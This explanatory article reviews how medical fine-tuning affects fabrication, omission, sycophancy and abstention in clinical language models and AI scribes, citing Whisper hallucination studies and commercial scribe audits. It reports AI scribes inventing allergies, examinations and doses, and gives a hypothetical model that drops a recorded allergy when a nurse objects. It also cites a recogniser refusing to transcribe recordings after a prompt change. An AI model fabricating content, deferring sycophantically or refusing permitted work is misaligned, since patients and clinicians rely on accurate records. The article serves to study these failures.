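# How medical fine-tuning changes fabrication and deference in clinical language models

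## What are clinical language models, and what do fabrication and deference mean?

A clinical language model is a large language model used for medical work. Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Hospitals, clinics and patients use clinical language models to answer medical questions, summarise long records and write up consultations. Some are general-purpose models inside a medical product. Others have had medical fine-tuning, which means further training a general-purpose model on medical text, questions, dialogues or images.

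A clinical model can invent content, leave content out, or agree with a user who is wrong. Medical training might be expected to reduce all three, since a model with more exposure to medicine should guess less, but this has to be tested. The evidence is easy to misread without knowing which part of a clinical system produced the text and exactly what each study counted.

### From the consultation to the signed note

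An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe how one is usually built. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text and labels each utterance with its speaker (diarisation). A language model then rewrites the labelled transcript as a structured note, typically under four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment, and plan. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and signs it. The note then enters the patient's electronic record, where it informs prescriptions, billing and later decisions.

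For their audit *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting notes with the transcripts. In one consultation, a clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies. The answer was inaudible on the recording, so it was lost before any software ran, but the finished note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that entry might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

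The allergy may have come from the recogniser, which could have filled the gap with words nobody spoke, or from the language model, which could have completed the allergy field by itself after the recogniser left the gap alone. Comparing the finished note with a reference transcript cannot show which component produced it.

Other errors can be traced to the speech recogniser. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that if it attaches the wrong speaker label, a symptom the patient reported can turn into a finding by the clinician. If it mishears a drug name, a unit or a quantity, nothing in the audio corrects the error, because the audio doesn't show the packaging. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of scribes under background noise, adds that small mishearings can pass through the language model and produce a well-formatted but wrong note. WER stands for word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition,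 which gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong "the".

The note-writing stage can also introduce errors when the transcript is perfect. In one telephone consultation in the audit, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the draft note included a physical-examination section describing the rash. Another note listed an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as performed in clinic that day, although the patient still had to book it. This stage can omit information too. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note kept the advice that followed from the diagnosis but left out the diagnosis.

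The clinician then signs the draft, turning it into a record that later readers take as fact. This is usually the last time someone who was in the room looks at the text, and the clinician may have very little time for it. Jaiswal and colleagues cite outpatient clinics in Indian government hospitals where one doctor handles more than 200 visits a day, at around two minutes each.

### How developers turn a general model into a medical one

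Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of general text. Continued pretraining resumes this process later on different material, such as medical papers or X-ray images paired with reports. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce worked answers to questions. Preference training uses judgements about which of several answers to the same question is better, and shifts the model towards the better ones. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, learn directly from these comparisons. Others first train a reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

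UltraMedical, a family of open medical models, is an example of the later training stages. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's open Llama 3 models at 8 and 70 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 410,000 medical instructions, with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and 190,000 general ones. For preference training, they took roughly 100,000 of the medical instructions, gathered answers from eight models and had GPT-4 rank them. They then trained the models to favour the top answer over a random lower-ranked one. Most of the judgement about what makes a good medical answer therefore came from another language model, although human experts corrected a small test set.

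Google's MedGemma was trained differently, and "medical fine-tuning" meant different things even for different versions of it. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), by Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a version with 4 billion parameters, built on Gemma 3. Google first retrained its image component on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, then continued pretraining the model on a mix that was one-tenth medical images. The last phase consisted of distillation, where a smaller model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher", and reinforcement learning. The text-only version with 27 billion parameters was given added medical data only in this last phase. Much of that data was exam questions, and it also included 200,000 synthetic questions that the teacher model had generated.

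| Medical model | General-purpose model it came from | Medical training |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1, 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Continued pretraining on images, distillation, reinforcement learning |
| MedGemma 1, 27B text-only | Gemma 3 27B | Distillation and reinforcement learning only |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | Gemma 3 4B | As for the first 4B model, with more scans, slides and records |
| UltraMedical, 8B and 70B | Llama 3, plain version | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training |
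| OpenBioLLM, 8B | Llama 3 8B, plain version | Fine-tuning on unreleased data, preference training |
| OpenBioLLM, 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Fine-tuning on unreleased data, preference training |
| Med42-v2, 8B and 70B | Llama 3 Instruct | Instruction tuning on about 1 billion tokens |

Google's MedGemma, the newest of these families, already has a second generation, which Mohta and Golden (2026) announced in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December 2026. It is built on Gemma 4, according to *MedGemma 2* (2026), a Spanish news report by Redacción Médica. Its small model correctly answers 82.3% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor.

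Developers can also fine-tune the speech recogniser. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* presents MedASR, an open recogniser that Google tuned for medical dictation. Retrieval systems, by contrast, look up guidelines or records and add them to the model's input when it answers, without changing its parameters.

### Fabrication and omission

Fabrication, which many papers call hallucination, is content that a model states without support from its source (the audio, transcript or record) or from medical knowledge. These are separate standards, and a text can fail either one.

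The rash from the telephone consultation is medically plausible, and the patient may well have had it, but the source doesn't support it because no one examined it. A reader who knows medicine but has no transcript cannot detect the error. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting hallucinated answers, gives an example of medically false text: a made-up reply in which aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells. There is no consultation to compare this reply with, but anyone with a pharmacology textbook can see the mistake, because aspirin blocks an enzyme that makes inflammatory compounds. Text can also be faithful to its source while reporting a medically false belief, as when a patient tells the doctor that antibiotics cured a viral cold and the note attributes that belief to the patient.

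An omission is clinically relevant information in the source that the generated text leaves out, like the missing gastroenteritis. Unlike a fabrication, it can occur in a note where every sentence is true. Identifying an omission also requires a judgement that identifying a fabrication mostly does not, because any summary drops material and somebody has to decide what was relevant. A single error can be both. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, the medication list included nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for menstrual cramps.

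Published studies classify these errors differently. Pandit and colleagues count incomplete answers as hallucinations, so "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat, is counted together with the invented aspirin mechanism. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content. Fox and colleagues count omissions separately and divide other errors into additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Their "wrong output" category includes a long-term blood-sugar reading of about 7.7% that became 7.0% in the note, which is fabrication under the definition above. Hallucination rates from these studies cannot be compared without checking which errors each study counted.

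### Sycophancy and abstention

Deference covers two behaviours, sycophancy and abstention. Sycophancy is accepting a user's claim even when the evidence contradicts it. Abstention is declining to answer, saying that the information is missing, or referring the question to a clinician. People confuse the two, perhaps because both can look like modesty.

Suppose a record lists a penicillin allergy and has no entry for tetanus vaccination. A nurse asks a model to summarise the allergies, then objects that the patient has none. If the model drops the allergy, it is being sycophantic, because the nurse has given no evidence against the record. If the nurse had pointed to a later test that ruled the allergy out, the model would have been right to change its answer. Next the nurse asks for the date of the last tetanus shot. The model abstains if it replies that the record has no date, and fabricates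 if it supplies one. The same model can be sycophantic about the allergy and fabricate the date.

A single deference score that combined giving way to false claims with abstaining when facts are missing could hide changes in both. Suppose a model is tested on the same 20 questions before and after medical fine-tuning. Ten include a false claim from the user, and ten ask about facts that the record lacks. Before fine-tuning, the model gives way on two of the first ten and abstains on seven of the second. Afterwards, it gives way on six and abstains on three. The combined count is nine both times, although the model has become worse at both tasks.

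A model that refers every question to a doctor never fabricates, but it is not useful, so a fair test has to include questions that the model can and should answer. Pandit and colleagues allowed abstention by adding a "not sure" option to a test that asked models to label an answer as hallucinated or not. A scribe would abstain by leaving a field blank or flagging it. Fox and colleagues found notes that instead supplied a name or sex never given in the consultation, including one that called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. These cases show that the products sometimes fill gaps, but the study did not count how often they flagged one, so it does not show how often they abstain.

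### Calibration

A model can also express degrees of doubt. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model has 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. The confidence may be a figure the model states in its answer, or one that researchers compute from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

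ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the fraction of those that are correct and confₖ their mean confidence. For 100 answers in three bins it might go like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.50 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 to 0.80 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
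| above 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 90% confident but right 70% of the time. Busy readers are least likely to check these answers.

ECE has limitations. Its formula takes absolute values, so a model that is underconfident by the same margins also scores 0.14. The result depends on the choice of bins. A model can also be well calibrated but inaccurate. If it answers 55% of questions correctly and assigns 55% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

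### Matched pairs and product audits

Researchers can isolate the effect of medical training on these behaviours by testing a matched pair, a medical model and its own base model, on the same tasks. "Base model" here means the general-purpose model from which developers made the medical one, though engineers also use the term more narrowly for a model that has only been pretrained. Both models share an architecture, a pretraining history and any flaws that came from it, so a reliable difference between them has to come from the medical model's additional training.

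To isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, a medical model has to be compared with the model it was built from, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues compared UltraMedical with Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, but they had built UltraMedical from plain Llama 3. A difference between the two therefore mixes the effect of medical data with the effect of Meta's instruction training. For Med42-v2, the Instruct version is the right comparison, according to M42 Health's *Llama3 Med42 70B* model card. OpenBioLLM needs a different comparison at each size. The model card *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, by aaditya, lists plain Llama 3 as the source of the small model. The text of aaditya's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 70B* card lists the Instruct version as the source of the large one, but the lineage entry at the foot of that card lists the plain version,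 so the large model's source is not certain.

Test conditions also have to match. In the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google ran MedGemma on medical benchmarks at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output, but ran the other models at their default temperatures. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes prompts optimised by hand for the medical model, and notes that changing the prompt sometimes changed scores significantly. These choices are acceptable for a product launch, but they make it harder to attribute a difference in scores to training alone.

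Comparing even a cleanly matched pair of models measures the effect of all the added training, not just its medical content. MedGemma 1.5 learned from specialist medical teacher models and an improved general-purpose one, and either could account for a change relative to Gemma 3. Separating their effects would take a third model, made from the same base with the same amount of non-medical training. Findings from matched pairs also may not apply to the strongest models, because such pairs exist mainly where developers publish their models, and the published ones are not the strongest. In Google's own MedQA results, MedGemma 27B scores 85.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that has since been superseded, scores 95.1%.

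An audit of a commercial scribe tests what clinicians actually use, but the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs. Between them are a speech recogniser, a language model, the vendor's instructions to that model, a note template and perhaps a filter, and the vendor rarely discloses how it trained any of them. The dropped diagnoses that Fox and colleagues found all came from one of the three products, in both of its note templates. They attribute the pattern to that product's note format, so the underlying model had probably not learned to leave out diagnoses. The inputs also differed, since two products received audio and one received a finished transcript. No product supplied a version number, so the team could date its notes to June and August 2026 but could not tie them to a particular model. To isolate the effect of training, an auditor would need the vendor to run the same product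 with the medical model and then with its base model.

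## How does speech recognition add words that nobody said?

Auditors cannot look inside a commercial scribe to see which component failed, but they can test a speech recogniser by itself on recordings whose exact words they know. Researchers have done this most often with Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can download. Whisper transcribes most speech accurately, but it sometimes writes whole sentences when nobody is speaking.

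### Why silence can produce sentences

Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into a numerical representation, and its decoder uses this to write the transcript one token at a time. As in a language model, each new token depends on the tokens already written, but it also depends on the audio. When someone speaks clearly, the audio leaves little doubt about the next token. Silence and noise don't favour any particular word, so the output depends mostly on which phrases were common in the training text. After "thank you for", the word "watching" is likely whether or not anyone said it. To write nothing, the decoder has to produce its end-of-text token immediately, and Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that the decoder is worst at stopping.

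Added text can also continue from real speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which a speaker mentioned picking up bread and peanut butter. Whisper transcribed this almost correctly, then added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, as a recipe might. When the researchers ran the same clip again, the added text also resembled a recipe, but it was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

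Some recognisers, such as Google's MedASR, have no decoder of this kind. MedASR uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns token probabilities to each short slice of audio without using the text written so far (Wu, Variani and colleagues, *MedASR*, 2026). One option for each slice is a blank, which adds no text. A CTC model can still mistake a cough for a word, but it is less prone to continue a sentence by itself.

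Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room, and the model wrote words for 61.9% of them. For music, the figure was 97.0%. Other tests of the same model on non-speech audio gave very different rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3%, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88%. The rate depends heavily on which sounds are tested, and none of these figures is a rate for consultations, which are mostly speech.

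### The 2023 Whisper tests and medical use

In the best-known study of Whisper on real speech, Koenecke and colleagues used 13,140 interview segments, averaging ten seconds each, from people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). They ran each segment through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. When the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the human transcript, the team checked them by hand.

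They found invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times. The rate is per ten-second segment, so the rate per consultation could be much higher. The team classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some described violence, including one that turned a speaker's unfinished remark about a boy and an umbrella into a story about a killing. Others gave people false names, relationships or illnesses, imitated video presenters, or directed readers to websites.

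Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Pauses are a likely reason, since 41% of the average aphasia segment contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But the link is modest, as segments with invented text were 29% non-vocal on average and segments without it were 26%. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people and non-native speakers could face the same problem, but tested neither group.

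By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same segments, and the team concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the competitors, because the team had chosen segments where Whisper had failed and had not also looked for segments where the other services failed.

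Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation, found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study. Nabla had fine-tuned the tool on medical language and estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. The company said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, but the article gives no error rate for the tool. Some developers told the reporters they had found invented text in half or nearly all of their own Whisper transcripts. Those accounts come from uncontrolled recordings, so they cannot be compared with the 1.4%.

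OpenAI had already advised against using Whisper in decision-making where errors could have serious consequences. In response to the investigation, it said it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in model updates. It gave a similar answer to Healthcare Brew for *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*.

### Why word error rate hides invented sentences

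Word error rate (WER) hardly changes when a recogniser invents a sentence. Researchers align the transcript with a human reference and count the errors:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a recogniser makes 50 small mistakes in a 1,000-word consultation, for a WER of 5%. If it also adds "I stopped taking my blood thinners about two weeks ago", those ten words raise the WER to 6%. If that sentence is added only once in 100 consultations of this length, it raises the overall WER by only 0.01 percentage points.

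In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) tested ten systems on 200 dental records read aloud. Whisper and Google's medical recogniser had the same median word error rate, 10.97%, but Whisper's transcripts contained invented text in 57 of the 200 cases and Google's in none. The invented text included requests to subscribe to a channel and discussions of tooth restorations that a reader could easily mistake for part of the record.

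WER is undefined for a silent clip because its denominator, the number of words in the reference, is zero. The scoring tool in *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) skips such segments, so it leaves out the audio where invented words are easiest to detect. The tool also reports a separate error rate for medical terms, which gives more weight to a wrong drug name but doesn't count an invented sentence that contains no term from the tool's list.

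### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI has released newer recognisers, including one in December 2025 and two more in July 2026. It reports that the December model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence, but it did not give the underlying rates. According to its *Speech to text* documentation, OpenAI will close its hosted Whisper service on 26 February 2027. Downloaded copies will keep working, and Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper large-v3 alone.

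The problem is not specific to OpenAI's systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three recent recognisers from other developers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, on files that contained only noise, and they wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. All three attach speech recognition to a large language model. A system trained to respond to uncertainty in the audio reduced the rate to 4.5%.

Recognisers that can follow instructions can also mistake speech for a command and refuse to transcribe it. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave models a clinical description of a speaker with impaired speech. With this description, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%, often for this reason. It also inserted far more text that nobody had said. Only the prompt changed, so this is not evidence about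 medical training.

Developers can also remove silence before transcription. A voice activity detector marks the stretches that contain speech, and the recogniser processes only those. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) shortened silences of more than five seconds for a test on cancer team meetings. Filtering helps, but not in every case. WhisperX, a version of Whisper with a built-in detector, still repeated phrases and found speech in background chatter when it transcribed clinical recordings for *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*. Background chatter is hard to filter out because it contains voices other than the patient's.

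Retraining a recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking can make it omit real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. In a medical setting, this would replace fabrications with omissions.

Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silent clips and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching," so that it had examples of when to write them and when not to. In tests on non-clinical recordings, the best version wrote words for 2.4% of room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without speech. Its accuracy across 58 languages also fell.

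### Does medical training make a recogniser invent less?

The most direct clinical evidence comes from the dental study and a later surgical study by the same group. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) had one person read 100 surgical case reports aloud and compared how eight systems transcribed them. They counted invented text separately from clinically significant errors, defined as mistakes that change the meaning in a way a reader might not notice and that could affect care.

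| System | Dental: median WER | Dental: transcripts with invented text (of 200) | Surgical: median WER | Surgical: transcripts with invented text (of 100) | Surgical: transcripts with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.97% | 57 | 11.73% | 5 | 44% |
| GPT4oTranscribe | 5.13% | 0 | 9.27% | 0 | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.06% | 0 | 9.31% | 0 | 48% |
| Heidi Health (scribe) | 5.40% | 0 | 5.44% | 1 | 54% |
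| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 12.33% | 0 | 14.89% | 0 | 68% |
| Dragon Medical One | 24.06% | 0 | 12.82% | 0 | 68% |

The medical recognisers from Amazon and Dragon invented no text in either test, and nor did two general-purpose ones, GPT4oTranscribe and Speechmatics. But the medical products had the highest share of surgical transcripts with a clinically significant error. A recogniser that invents no sentences can still get words wrong, as Dragon did when it turned "sleeve gastrectomy" into "vasectomy". Both studies used prepared text read aloud, which has fewer hesitations and interruptions than a consultation, so recognisers probably invent text more often in practice than they did in these tests.

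The dental study comes close to comparing medical and general training within one company. Dragon Medical One, which is trained for healthcare, had a lower median word error rate than Dragon Professional Anywhere, a general dictation product (24.06% against 33.91%), but both had zero inventions. The study does not establish that the two products share a base model.

Wu and colleagues, who developed MedASR, conclude that they eliminated the hallucination problems of large general-purpose recognisers, but they report only word error rate (WER) and do not count invented words. Google trained MedASR on more than 4,500 hours of medical recordings, mostly physicians' dictation, and on dictation it did much better than Whisper large-v3. On mock primary-care consultations, however, Behling measured a WER of 42.8% for MedASR and 19.1% for a small version of Whisper, although their error rates on medical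 terms were close. MedASR and Whisper also have different architectures, so comparing how many words each invents would not isolate the effect of medical training.

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Whisper large-v2 before and after fine-tuning on nurses' speech from a Taiwanese hospital, where staff mix Mandarin and English. Fine-tuning reduced the recogniser's error rate from 44.79% to 6.67%. GPT-4o then wrote structured notes from each version's transcripts of 327 recordings, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compared the notes with human transcripts. The judge found unsupported content in 20% of notes from the original recogniser and 7.95% from the fine-tuned one. The rate was 8.56% for notes written from the human transcripts, so the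 fine-tuned recogniser added no measurable fabrication.

This is good evidence that training on local clinical speech can reduce fabrication in the final note. It does not show that the recogniser added fewer made-up sentences, because a misheard drug name would also count as unsupported content. The benefit may be smaller at other hospitals, because the training and test recordings came from the same one.

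No published study appears to compare how many words a speech recogniser invents before and after medical training. Such a test would be especially useful for designs like Parrotlet-a, a recogniser for Indian healthcare that, according to *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), joins Whisper's encoder to MedGemma. A medically trained decoder may be more likely to fill a pause with a symptom or a dose than with a request to subscribe, and clinicians would find that harder to spot.

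### What happens when the audio is gone

The note-writing model usually receives the transcript as plain text, with nothing to show which words were spoken. It may drop an invented "thank you for watching", which has no place in a medical note. But an invented "I stopped taking my blood thinners" fits under the subjective heading, so a model that accurately summarizes the transcript would add it to the patient's record.

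A language model can use context to correct some recognition errors. In the surgical study, O'Kane and colleagues used GPT-5 to correct the GPT4oTranscribe transcripts, which reduced the share of transcripts with a clinically significant error from 53% to 30%. GPT-5 also introduced four new errors, including "malignant" in place of "malformation". It changed the non-existent drug "flucocytosine" to flucloxacillin, because the patient's infection made the intended drug clear. It did not restore a "60%" that had become "6%", because both were plausible. An invented sentence that suits the consultation would be similarly hard to correct, because the context would not contradict it.

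Checking the note against the transcript does not expose a false sentence that speech recognition added, because the sentence appears in both. Su and colleagues could detect recognition errors in their notes only because they had human transcripts of the original recordings. Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla's tool erased the audio for what the company called data safety reasons. Once the audio is gone, the clinician can check the note only against their own memory and the patient's. Keeping the audio until the clinician signs the note would allow a check against the recording, but the provider would have to store sensitive conversations for longer.

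## How often do AI-written notes and summaries contain invented or missing content?

Studies of AI scribes usually count errors from the speech recogniser and the note-writing model together. Their results range from about one fabricated sentence in 70 to at least one error in almost every note. Much of this range arises because some researchers count sentences and others count notes, and because reviewers disagree about which mistakes are serious enough to include.

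### An audit of three commercial scribes

The most detailed count comes from the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues. The aspirin allergy and the missing gastroenteritis diagnosis described earlier also come from this audit. The authors work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output. They used none of its products in the audit and released their prompts and findings, but Composo could still benefit if the results persuade hospitals to pay for more testing.

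Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and seeded 30 of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. The three products generated 565 notes, because one of them wrote up each consultation in two templates.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times for possible errors. Eleven searches each looked for a particular type of error, and one looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript. They were told to reject a proposed error if they could reasonably defend the note. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This panel upheld 618 findings.

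Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The count of 618 errors includes duplicates, because different searches often found the same error, and the team's main estimate is about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3%, which counts each note once.

None of the scribes had a patient record. In a hospital, the record would often supply the patient's name and sex, and the scribe would have the date of the visit. Without that information, one note described a patient who said his name was John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. Another replaced "yesterday" with a specific date in August 2026, which the product calculated from the day of the test. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

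The rate was 21.3% for one product and 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. The product with the lowest rate had received transcripts instead of audio, so it could not make speech recognition errors, and the authors advise against ranking the three. Rates also varied with the consultations, from 43.4% of notes for the UK recordings to 13.5% for ten scenarios that one author wrote without knowing about the planted details. The overall rate of 31.3% depends on the mix of consultations, so it is not an estimate for everyday practice.

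The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. In another, the note replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. Some errors came from words actually spoken in the consultation. One clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

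Two of the three products documented physical examinations, such as that of the rash, for remote consultations in which the transcript shows that none took place. The audit found this in ten consultations and recorded 42 findings, which amount to about 13 distinct errors. The notes presented what patients reported over the telephone as the clinician's own observations. A later doctor could reasonably use such an entry as a baseline and conclude that a rash had spread or a swelling had gone down, even though nobody had examined it at the original consultation.

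The ten consultations don't provide a rate because the recordings weren't reliably labelled to show which of the others were remote. A similar error could occur with measurements. One patient reported a home temperature reading of 37°C, and the note listed it among the clinician's observations as 13.7°C.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings against the notes and transcripts. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other role in it upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples were small, but most of the published findings are probably real errors. The clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate findings that the panel had rated important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be real errors, without knowing which findings had been rejected.

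### How the reviewer's standard changes the count

If clinicians accept errors that the panel rejected, the audit's result depends on how strict the panel was. Fox and colleagues tested this on 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same evidence and settings as before and changed only the review instruction.

The original instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or if the note was at all defensible, for example as a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or a mistake too minor to matter. The lenient instruction told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. Claude Opus 5 verified 9.3% of candidates under the original instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

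| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The rate also depended on the reviewer. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate, because there is no outside standard for how serious a mistake must be to count. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the panel had verified in this sample and added 889, so the two instructions set different thresholds on the same scale of seriousness.

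The instruction also changed which kinds of error were most common. Across the whole audit, the strict panel verified 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Omissions are easier to reject under a strict instruction because they depend on a judgement of relevance. The instruction made the most difference for text under the wrong heading, where 4.3% of candidates were verified under the strict instruction and 88.5% under the lenient one.

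Companies testing their own products have also found that the measured error rate depends on how notes are reviewed. In a vendor study by Vachhani and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes flagged for hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. For example, if a patient takes metformin and the note lists type 2 diabetes, which nobody mentioned, one reviewer may call this a fabrication and another a sensible inference. In a second vendor study, by Bergman and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%.

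An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the reviewers were given. If a hospital compares a vendor's 6% with an auditor's 31%, the difference may come from how the reviewers judged errors, and the scribe with the lower published rate may not be more accurate.

### From errors per sentence to errors per note

Some of the lowest published rates are calculated per sentence. The largest study of this kind, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), compared 18 ways of producing notes, which differed mostly in the prompts and steps used with GPT-4. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a note-writing product. Each method was tested on 25 consultations, giving 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript, and a senior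 clinician settled disagreements.

The reviewers found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that the notes had left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Per note, there were about 0.4 fabricated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions were about nine times as common. The percentages make the gap look smaller because they have different denominators. A consultation contains nearly four times as many sentences as its note, and many of them are greetings or small talk.

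The doctors rated 44% of fabrications and 17% of omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Omissions were much more common overall, so major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but a clinician signs a whole note. If every sentence has the same chance of containing a fabrication, and a fabrication in one sentence doesn't make another more likely, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is:

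1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

That is about 26%. The notes in this study averaged 29 sentences, which gives 35%.

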